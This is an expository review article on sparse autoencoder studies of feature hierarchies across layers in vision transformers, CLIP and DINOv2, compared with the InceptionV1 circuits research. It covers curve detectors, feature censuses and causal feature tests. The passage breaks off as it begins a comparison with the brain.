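# Feature hierarchies by layer in vision transformers and CLIP, as shown by sparse dictionaries

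## Vision transformers, CLIP and sparse dictionaries

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Vision transformers have taken over much of the work of convolutional networks, the older type of image model. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network that researchers have studied unit by unit, the early layers detect edges and textures and the late layers detect objects. Most of the evidence on whether vision transformers, including the image half of OpenAI's CLIP, follow the same order comes from sparse dictionaries. These are small networks that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into separate parts, called features, that a person can try to name.

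Vision transformers may not order features from edges to objects as convolutional networks do, because the two kinds of network take in an image differently. A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network computes from a small window of pixels. Each later layer combines neighbouring windows, so the receptive field (the part of the image that can influence a unit) grows with depth. A first-layer unit cannot detect a large dog because the dog does not fit in its window. Some of the order from edges to objects in convolutional networks therefore follows from the wiring alone.

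Attention, which moves information between squares in a transformer, is not limited to such a window. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and found that some attention heads in its lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others stay local. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found the same mixture in the lowest layers of models trained on 300 million images, but only long-range heads in the highest layers. Large models trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images) had too little data to learn local attention in their lowest layers, and they performed much worse.

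There is still a reason to expect simple features in the early layers. A single attention layer can average information from across the whole image, but recognizing that a set of edges forms a wheel probably takes several layers.

### From pixels to tokens

The usual input is a square image of 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

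a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns them into a vector, which in the "Base" size of the model is also 768 numbers long. This vector is a patch token, and the model updates it layer by layer. Model names record the sizes: ViT-B/16 is the Base model, with 12 layers and 16-pixel patches, and ViT-L is the Large model, with 24 layers. Patch size matters for what a feature can show. A model with 32-pixel patches has only 49 patch tokens for the same image, so a small object may sit entirely inside one of them.

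Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so the model adds to each patch token a learned vector for its slot in the grid, called a position embedding. These vectors carry no information about the grid before training, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that training gives nearby patches similar position embeddings, as it does patches in the same row or column. Each patch's location is therefore available to every later layer as part of its token.

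The sequence also includes a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It takes in information from the other tokens through attention, and its final state serves as the model's summary of the image.

Every layer then does two things. Its attention heads compute, for each token, a query, a key and a value; the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first. After that a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token separately. Its hidden units are what most authors mean by a transformer's neurons. With LN for a rescaling step and MSA for the attention heads together, layer $\ell$ computes

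$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and leaves what was already there in place. A colour signal from layer 1 can still be present at layer 12, so finding a feature in a late layer does not show that the late layer computed it.

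The class token and the patch tokens also change most at different depths. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of what each layer passes along unchanged with the size of what it adds. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through mostly unchanged, while the patch tokens changed a good deal. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

Some patch tokens stop describing their own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the tokens in a large model end up with roughly ten times the norm (the length of the vector) of the others. In a 40-layer model, these outlier tokens separated from the rest around layer 15, mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. A simple linear model could recover the position of a normal token 41.7% of the time, but that of an outlier only 22.8% of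 the time. Outliers held more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft, a classifier given one outlier token was right in 79.1% of cases, compared with 17.1% for a classifier given one normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They found outliers in supervised and CLIP-type models too, and removed them by training with a few extra tokens, called registers, that can store this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' activations, without retraining.

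The definition of an outlier token is a little loose. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 as the cut-off for one model because its tokens fell into two clear groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model as outliers, even where they don't form a separate group. Under either definition, outlier tokens can mislead anyone interpreting features by location, since a feature that fires on a patch of empty sky may relate to an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture.

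### Three ways to train the same network

CLIP learns from images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs one vector. From a batch of $N$ pairs the model has to pick out the $N$ true pairings among all $N \times N$ possible ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

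$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term of CLIP's loss measures how well the model matches each image to its text, and the second measures how well it matches each text to its image. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish an image's true caption from 32,767 others. The vision transformer versions compute the image vector from the class token alone, so the loss sets no direct target for the patch tokens.

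DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) is trained without captions or labels. A "student" network learns to match a "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and each maps its class token to a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes. The student minimises $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, where $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $p_s$ the student's. A second loss of the same form trains the student to match the teacher's output for patches masked in the student's input. This gives patch tokens their own training target, which they lack in CLIP. The training set held 142 million images. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on text may lose pixel-level detail.

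A supervised classifier has the narrowest task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a small output network to the class token and trained the whole model to pick the right category from a fixed list. The list had 1,000 categories for ImageNet and about 18,000 for the largest dataset they used. Training does not directly reward distinctions outside the list, which usually leaves out details that a caption can mention, such as a flag, a mood or the words on a sign.

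### Sparse autoencoders

The usual reason for not analyzing individual neurons is that many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network with more things to represent than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

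Cammarata disputed this account in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread the InceptionV1 evidence, and that architectural problems and weak tools had made the model's late neurons look like arbitrary mixtures. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. *Media Monitor* (2026) names Chris Potts of Stanford and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center among those sceptical of the wider argument. Work on language models lends some support to Cammarata's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse and predictable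 units.

For vision transformers, the direct comparison still favours dictionary features over neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind test that randomly mixed the two, with 640 displays per layer. Both the researchers and 16 outside participants found the dictionary features clearly easier to interpret at every layer. However, the test used only one style of display, so it doesn't fully address Cammarata's complaint, which is partly about displays.

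A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of sparse dictionary, takes the residual-stream vector $x$ of one token and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the TopK version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ scores every feature, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ sums the kept features' directions, weighted by their scores, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is its activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$. A smaller extra term trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct the remaining error.

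Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used the older design, which sets no fixed number of active features and charges a price for activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. The L1 term $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the activations, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Their dictionary for CLIP had 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 numbers in each vector.

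L0 is the number of features active on one token. In a TopK dictionary it equals $k$, which the researcher chooses, but in an L1 dictionary it can vary between tokens and layers, so it has to be measured. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted 300 to 700 active features on CLIP's patch tokens, with higher counts near the centre of the image.

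Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each layer they study, because each layer adds to the residual stream and directions that reconstruct layer 2 well may not work for layer 10. The *residual replacement* study required every dictionary to leave less than 15% of the signal unexplained, and found that deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more features, or more of them active at once, to meet that threshold. Because the dictionaries are trained separately, feature 80 in one layer has no built-in relation to feature 80 in the next, so following a feature through the network requires matching directions or tracing effects. Coverage also varies, with *VisualScratchpad* (2026) using dictionaries for six of the 24 layers in CLIP's Large model and Joseph and colleagues covering every layer of a Base model.

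### How researchers read a feature

A dictionary supplies directions and activations without names. Researchers usually name a feature by running many images through the model and looking for what the images that activate it most strongly have in common. Stevens and colleagues also highlight the active patches within each image. A feature can fire on every example of a concept and still represent something else. When Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's dictionary for a "Brazil" feature, they found one that fired on their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

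Early-layer features are hard to interpret from whole images alone, because a feature may fire on a single patch out of 196. Someone who sees nine photographs with nothing in common will call such a feature meaningless. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows the maximally activating patches next to the images, which makes the early features consistently readable. One of them detects L-shaped corners, but does not fire when the patch grid splits the corner. For late layers, the paper also shows class labels and the output categories that the feature's direction favours.

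The last step is to sort features into kinds. The same team labelled 200 features per layer in a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in all, using eleven categories: line, shape, colour, texture, semantic, object, background, positional, miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. Choosing between categories takes judgement. A dog's nose counts as an object, while a concept that recurs across images but is hard to name in a single word counts as semantic. Stevens and colleagues use a stricter check, in which they change one feature's activation, rebuild the token, add back the part that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, and see whether the model's output changes as expected from the feature's name.

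Counting labels of this kind at each layer gives a depth profile, which shows how the kinds of feature change from the first layer to the last. There are three views of what these profiles show. The first is that transformers follow much the same progression as InceptionV1, with colours and lines early and objects late. The second is that transformers also arrange their features by other principles, such as position, the share of the image that a feature covers, and the type of token on which it fires. The third is that the measured progression depends partly on the method, including how the dictionary is trained and how its features are displayed and labelled.

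## What was documented in InceptionV1

Researchers worked out the progression from edges to objects mainly in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014 and trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The network has about 10,000 neurons, and between 2017 and 2021 a small group, first at Google and later mostly at OpenAI, studied many of them one at a time. The group published its findings in the online journal Distill, largely in a series called the Circuits thread. None of that work used sparse dictionaries, which researchers first applied to InceptionV1 in 2024.

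The InceptionV1 work supports three separate claims. First, simple features appear in earlier layers than complex ones. Second, features come in families that cover a range, such as curve detectors for every orientation. Third, the weights show that the network computes later features from earlier ones, such as curves from lines. The first claim could be true of a transformer even if the other two were not. For example, its late layers might detect wheels without using the curves that its early layers detect.

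### Edges first, objects last

In a convolutional network, a neuron is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) investigated what a neuron responds to by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the neuron fire more strongly. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause. The synthetic pictures can mislead too, because they often show only one of the things that activate a neuron. The picture for one neuron in mixed4a seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several deliberately different pictures, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur. It also fired on a spoon with a similar texture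 and colour.

The Circuits researchers later examined the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers. The first layer, conv2d0, mostly contains colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one orientation. Many neurons in conv2d1 also detect edges, but they still respond if the edge shifts slightly or its light and dark sides are swapped. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the neurons detect lines, and the first detectors for tiny curves and corners appear. The next layer, mixed3a, has detectors for larger curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. It also has high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurry patterns on the other, such as where a sharp object meets an out-of-focus background. The fifth layer, mixed3b, has detectors for object boundaries, parted fur and very small heads.

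The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes what neurons in the deeper layers respond to. Complexity jumps at mixed4a, where neurons respond to dog eyes, birds and bookshelves. Neurons respond to wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes in mixed4c, to snouts and snake heads in mixed4d, to particular animal species in mixed4e, and to candles, brass instruments and traffic lights in mixed5a. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the same work, gives the order as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects.

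This order describes the mix of neurons in each layer, and simple features continue well past the layers where they first appear. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons that detect one hue surrounded by its opposite as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Some neurons in mixed4e still detect textures, such as those of bread and cauliflower. The clearest objects are not in the last layer, mixed5b. Pictures for its neurons were mostly nonsensical collages, although Cammarata has since disputed that late neurons are so disordered.

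The catalogue also depends on the judgement of a few people, who spent only a few minutes looking at some neurons and considered some of their groups to be categories of convenience. It establishes a broad order but doesn't give the layer-by-layer percentages that later studies of transformers report.

### Curve detectors and other families

Curve detectors are the best-studied neuron family. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.

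To check that these neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, the Circuits team measured tuning curves, a method from neuroscience that plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. They rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. As that neuron's response fell, the response of the neuron with the next orientation rose. The team then drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some drawings activated neurons 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii and partially to straight edges at the right angle. Barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

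A curve detector fires at only about 10% of image positions. For one neuron, which fired at 11%, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but many weak ones came from images in which Cammarata had noticed no curve. Because strong activations are so rare, the team also weighted each case by the size of the activation. On that measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The other 45% leaves some doubt about what else the neuron detects, though the team attributed much of it to labelling errors, because a closer look at many of the "unrelated" images revealed faint curves. Anyone who names a feature from its maximally activating images sees only the strongest activations and misses these weaker, less clear cases.

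Other families vary in scale, hue or reflection. Circle detectors, for example, range from small in early layers to large in later layers. Rotated copies are common in early layers, while mirrored pairs, such as left-facing and right-facing snouts, become more common in the middle layers, probably because photographs show dogs facing both ways but seldom upside down. Some families are missing members.

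InceptionV1 learned rotated copies of some features, although nothing in its design requires them. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position, so it does not need a separate copy for each place, but it has to learn each rotation separately. As a check, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It learned versions of several feature families that InceptionV1 had learned without this constraint, including curve, boundary and fur detectors.

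### Reading construction from the weights

A neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer and sets negative results to zero, so researchers can inspect its inputs directly. *Zoom In* shows the 5 by 5 grid of weights from an early curve detector in mixed3a to a full curve detector in mixed3b with the same orientation. The weights are strongly positive along the arc of a curve and zero or slightly negative around it, so the later neuron fires when short curves line up along that arc. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. This probably helps explain why curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b do not respond to them at all.

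In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building the circuit by hand. They set about 50,000 weights so that edges combined into lines and early curves, and those into full curves. On synthetic curves, the hand-built neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, though they worked less well with colour and texture. The experiment shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves, but not what the many smaller weights in the real network do.

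*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. All of them take input from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, and they differ only in how the spatial arrangement of their weights is rotated. Eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to these detectors help detect boundaries. The paper also reports similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This is some evidence that a given feature appears at a fairly stable depth in convolutional networks.

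There is less evidence for objects. *Zoom In* traces one dog-head circuit across four layers, in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other before joining in neurons that respond to both. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. A car detector in mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, however, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This makes neuron-by-neuron tracing much harder, and a sparse dictionary should help.

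### Sparse dictionaries on a known network

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained L1 sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers. The dictionaries ranged from twice the size of their input in conv2d0 to eight times in mixed3a and mixed3b. Most image positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with strong activations. Training used 5 billion activations. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, not just the images that activated it most.

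The ten curve neurons leave gaps, two of them large, in the range of curve orientations they respond to well. Gorton repeated the tests with synthetic curves and found dictionary features that matched the known neurons, plus others that filled several of the gaps.

The dictionaries also split polysemantic neurons. One neuron in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers could not classify, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A neuron in mixed3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

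A third neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it into two single-curve features and a leftover feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected a fault in the dictionary and trained two more with larger L1 penalties. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. The features a dictionary finds therefore depend partly on its training settings, even for simple curves.

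Gorton presents these results as early examples, without a systematic count. The original dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b each covered only one branch, which is one of several sets of filters that run in parallel within a layer. Later dictionaries trained on all of mixed3b suggest that many features are spread across branches, so the original ones probably missed some. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the branch Gorton used, so the curve results are fairly reliable.

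Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a dictionary to predict, from one image's activations in mixed3b, the activations for rotated and mirrored copies of that image. The dictionary's features clustered more clearly than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the clusters largely matched the feature families people had proposed by hand. The method also showed that a line feature matches itself after half a turn, whereas a curve feature does so only after a full turn. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since built such symmetries into the autoencoder itself.

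*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied TopK dictionaries with 32 active features to mixed4a through mixed4e. In the branch with the widest filters, features progressed from animals in particular poses to general animal parts and then to particular species. One circuit runs from left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through animal faces in mixed4c, to white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. It fits the older dog-head circuit, but it is a single example.

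In all this work, researchers could compare a dictionary's features with neurons they already understood. Vision transformers have no comparably detailed catalogue of neurons, so a dictionary's mistakes are harder to catch.

### How much the receptive field explains

InceptionV1's design fixes how fast the receptive field grows. If layer $\ell$ has filters $k_\ell$ pixels wide and each earlier layer $i$ moves its filter in steps of $s_i$, the width of the receptive field is

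$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\prod_{i<\ell} s_i ,$$

counting pooling steps, which merge neighbouring positions, as layers. The first layer of InceptionV1 sees 7 pixels. Following the widest filters, the figure rises to 19 pixels in conv2d2, 59 in mixed3a, 91 in mixed3b, 171 in mixed4a and 235 in mixed4b. The whole image is 224 pixels wide.

These widths rule out large objects in the first few layers, and they are also consistent with how particular shapes grow from layer to layer. Mixed3b detects arcs with a radius of 60 pixels, but a full circle of that radius is 120 pixels across, which is too wide for that layer. Large circle detectors appear in mixed4a, and Olah and colleagues show that the weights build them from the curves in mixed3b.

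But the receptive field only limits how much of the image a neuron can respond to. It doesn't force late neurons to detect anything complex, and it doesn't explain why features come in rotated families. From mixed4b onwards, about halfway through the network, a neuron near the centre can in principle draw on the entire image, yet the progression from parts to species continues for several more layers.

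The later part of the progression probably has two other causes. Distinguishing a hundred or so dog breeds takes several layers of computation even when the whole dog is in view. Training also pushes the final layers to separate ImageNet's categories. Both causes apply to a vision transformer trained on the same labels, but the limit on receptive fields does not. If this account is right, transformers should differ from InceptionV1 mostly in their early layers.

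## The case that the same progression appears in transformers

Vision transformers appear to repeat the progression from edges to objects even though their attention heads can reach across the image from the first layer, so limits on the receptive field probably don't explain the whole order. The best evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for which researchers sorted about 6,600 dictionary features by hand. In three models, each trained differently, colours and lines were mostly in the early layers and objects mostly in the late ones. The paper presents this as support for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and connect them in similar ways.

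### A census of features

Earlier studies of vision transformers had mostly covered late layers and shown a few examples. Automatic naming tools could cover more features, but they usually use CLIP to match images against a fixed list of concepts, so they tend to miss anything that CLIP represents poorly. The team therefore labelled the features by hand.

It used a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of the same size with 14-pixel patches and registers. For each layer, it trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of ImageNet images, using the class token, the patch tokens and any registers together. It then labelled 200 features per layer. The total works out at eleven layers per model, which the paper numbers from 0 to 10, although each model has 12. The labellers used these definitions:

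| Category | What the labellers had to see |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle, within a patch |
| Colour | A consistent colour or a sudden change of colour |
| Texture | A repeating pattern or texture |
| Object | A concrete thing that can be identified, such as a dog, a dog's nose or the sky |
| Semantic | A consistent high-level concept, even if no single word describes it |
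| Background | Everything in the image except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever it contains |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual similarity that fits none of the other categories |
| Polysemantic | Several separate groups of patches or images |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing in common |

In the supervised model, colour and line features dominate the early layers, and high-level features such as objects become more prominent in later layers. The team reports similar patterns for CLIP and DINOv2. These findings come from a count over a large sample, which is much stronger evidence than a few hand-picked pictures. They confirm that the first claim about InceptionV1, that simple features tend to appear before complex ones, also holds for transformers.

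The count shows the broad trend more reliably than the details. The paper charts the shares without stating percentages. If the team picked its 200 features at random, a category that made up half of a layer's features would usually make up between 43% and 57% of the sample, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The team labelled fewer than 7% of the more than 3,000 features in layer 8 of the supervised model.

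The definitions also limit what the census can show. They put a dog and a dog's nose in the same category, so the census can show that objects and their parts appear in later layers than lines, but not that parts come before whole objects, as they did in Google's summary of InceptionV1. Lines and shapes count as such only if they fit within a patch, so a large circle that spans several patches has no obvious category. This probably makes shapes look more concentrated in the early layers than they are.

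Labelling is also subjective, as the team acknowledges. Its members grouped similar features and repeatedly checked one another's interpretations, which should have removed many obvious mistakes. But the paper doesn't mention hiding the layer number from the labellers, and people who expect edges in early layers and objects in late ones might label ambiguous features to match. I doubt this created the whole trend, since few people would mistake a patch of plain green for an animal's face, but it could make the trend look cleaner than it is.

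Counting the features in a dictionary also does not measure what the model is doing at a given moment, because each feature counts once however often it fires. The team found that features that fire more often tend to fire more strongly. In the middle layers, the features often fell into two groups, one that fired frequently and one that fired selectively. A layer could therefore have many object features in its dictionary while a few common colour or texture features accounted for much of its activity.

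### From corners to foreheads

The L-shaped corner detector described earlier, which the paper labels L0#5 (layer 0, feature 5), misses corners that the patch grid splits. InceptionV1's filters slide across the image in small steps, so they don't miss corners along a coarse grid in this way. Attention could in principle join the two halves of a split corner, but it doesn't do so for this feature.

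L5#156, a feature about halfway through the network, responds to the foreheads of various animals, even though they look different. Recognizing a forehead requires some information about the surrounding face, because a patch of brown fur could equally come from a leg. The feature is therefore evidence that the middle layers combine information from several patches and can represent different-looking things as the same kind of thing.

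These two features were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish how common such features are, but they help explain the census results. Each patch token starts with the colours of one small square, and most of what the first layer can easily detect is already in that square. This partly replaces the limit that the receptive field sets in a convolutional network. The researchers note that early features in vision transformers tend to be more tied to patches than those in convolutional networks. The main difference between the two architectures therefore appears in the early layers, as expected from the account of receptive fields.

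### How readable the features are

The order of the labels across layers would mean little if the labels at some depths were guesses, so the team checked them with the blind comparison of features and neurons mentioned earlier. Raters judged whether each display was interpretable, with "yes" worth 1 point, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0, and briefly explained their answer. The outside raters were undergraduate and graduate students with no special knowledge of the field, and each spent about two hours on the task.

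Early and late layers generally scored better than the middle ones. The researchers attribute the dip to abstract features that take effort to understand, such as those for the narrow space between two objects or for geometric ideas like vanishing points. They point to similar observations in language models.

The display may be another reason. Its cropped patches mainly help with early features and its class labels with late ones, so both may help less with middle-layer features. The ratings are consistent with both this explanation and the team's own.

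The evidence for the progression is strongest at its two ends. Researchers can be fairly confident that a layer 0 feature detects green or that a layer 10 feature detects a freight car. They know less about the steps in between, where InceptionV1 has many of its textures, patterns and object parts. A feature for a vanishing point does not fit easily anywhere in a progression from edges to objects.

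### Curve detectors in the second layer

The second claim about InceptionV1 was that its features come in families. After finding curve detectors during the labelling, the team tested them with a version of the tuning curves that the Circuits researchers had used. It generated images in which every patch contained a curve, and varied the angle and curvature. For each feature $i$ and angle $\theta$, it then took the highest activation on any patch $p$ at any curvature $c$:

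$$T_i(\theta) = \max_{c}\;\max_{p}\; z_i(p;\theta,c).$$

Plotting $T_i$ against the angle shows which way a curve must face to activate the feature. Each curve detector in the supervised model's second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full range. This result comes from measured responses to controlled images, so it depends less on judgement than the category labels do. The claim about families holds in a transformer too, at least for curves.

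The match with InceptionV1 is looser than the shared name suggests. InceptionV1's best-known curve detectors respond to arcs with a 60-pixel radius. Across a 16-pixel patch, such an arc departs from a straight line by only about half a pixel. A test with one curve in each patch must therefore mostly use much tighter curves, closer to the tiny ones that InceptionV1 detects in its third layer. A transformer might detect larger curves by combining patches, but these tuning curves don't test that.

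Taking the maximum also hides how selective a feature is, because a feature that responds to one specific curvature can produce the same peak as one that responds to a wide range. The transformer study reports no equivalent of the Circuits team's tests across radii or of Cammarata's hand-labelling, so its curve detectors may respond to things other than curves. It also tested only this family of visual patterns, which leaves open whether transformers have counterparts to InceptionV1's other families, such as its mirrored animal heads.

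### Layer by layer in CLIP

Two other studies describe the same order in CLIP, with less systematic evidence. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced PatchSAE, an L1 dictionary trained on both the class token and the patch tokens. Their main dictionary had 49,152 features and was trained on layer 11 of CLIP's 12-layer ViT-B/16. For comparison, they trained others on layers 2, 5 and 8 with the same settings.

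They compared the layers by looking at the three most active features in each one for a single patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The layer 11 features represented the bridge itself, and those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The layer 2 features were harder to interpret and seemed to respond only to the selected patch. This sequence fits the progression well, but it comes from only three features per layer on one patch of one image.

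The difficulty with layer 2 may come partly from how Lim and colleagues chose each feature's example images. They ranked images by a feature's average activation over all patches, which favours features that cover large areas. The census avoided this problem by ranking individual patches as well.

Lim and colleagues also report the average number of features active per token, which was 243 in layer 2, 299 in layer 5, 182 in layer 8 and 149 in layer 11. The raw reconstruction error rose fivefold from layer 2 to layer 11, so the late dictionary may have used fewer features because it left more out. The drop therefore doesn't show that late layers need fewer features because each one represents something larger, such as a whole bridge. The census dictionaries, all held to the same standard of accuracy, generally used more features per token in later layers.

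PatchSAE offers better evidence than the bridge for the late end of the progression. CLIP classified 68.25% of ImageNet images correctly without extra training, and 64.82% when the researchers replaced its layer 11 activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. Removing the features most often active for a given class from the reconstruction sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features had little effect until the number became large. Features in layer 11 therefore carry information that CLIP uses to tell classes apart. The researchers did not repeat the test in earlier layers, so it can't show that such information builds up with depth.

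They also adopted a measure from Hugo Fry's *Towards multimodal interpretability* (2024) that could put a number on the progression. For each feature, let $p_c$ be the share of its total activation, over the images that illustrate it, that comes from images of class $c$. Its label entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

A feature that fires only on hens has a label entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on many classes has a high entropy. If features become more specific to objects with depth, average label entropy should fall. The measure needs no human labeller, but it doesn't distinguish colours from textures, and a feature for dogs in general would score higher than one for a single breed. Lim and colleagues used it mainly to explore layer 11 of CLIP, where some features still represented simple or general properties, as some do in the late layers of InceptionV1. For example,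 two pictures of hens shared a "hen" feature but differed in others, including one for yellow.

*VisualScratchpad* extends the comparison to CLIP's larger ViT-L, with dictionaries of 32,768 features at layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 (numbered from 0 to 23). It reports colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in middle layers and whole scenes in the deepest ones. Scenes go a step beyond the usual account of InceptionV1, which ends with objects. The evidence is again examples rather than counts. Lim and Choi also led this study and followed PatchSAE's training method, so the two studies' agreement is not fully independent.

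The study does include some causal tests at layer 18, about four-fifths of the way through the encoder. The researchers chose this layer because its features matched objects well, and they ran the tests on LLaVA-Next-8B, a language model that receives images through CLIP. When shown a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, LLaVA described a duck. After the researchers switched off the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. The model's caption for an underwater photograph covered four topics, and switching off one group of features removed only the matching topic. These tests show that some late features do represent the objects they appear to, but the tests involve only a few images and one layer.

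### A comparison with the brain

Human labels are a weak point in most of this evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoided them by comparing dictionary features with brain activity. The human visual system also has a rough order, in which early areas respond to edges and curvature, and later areas include regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes, written words or food.

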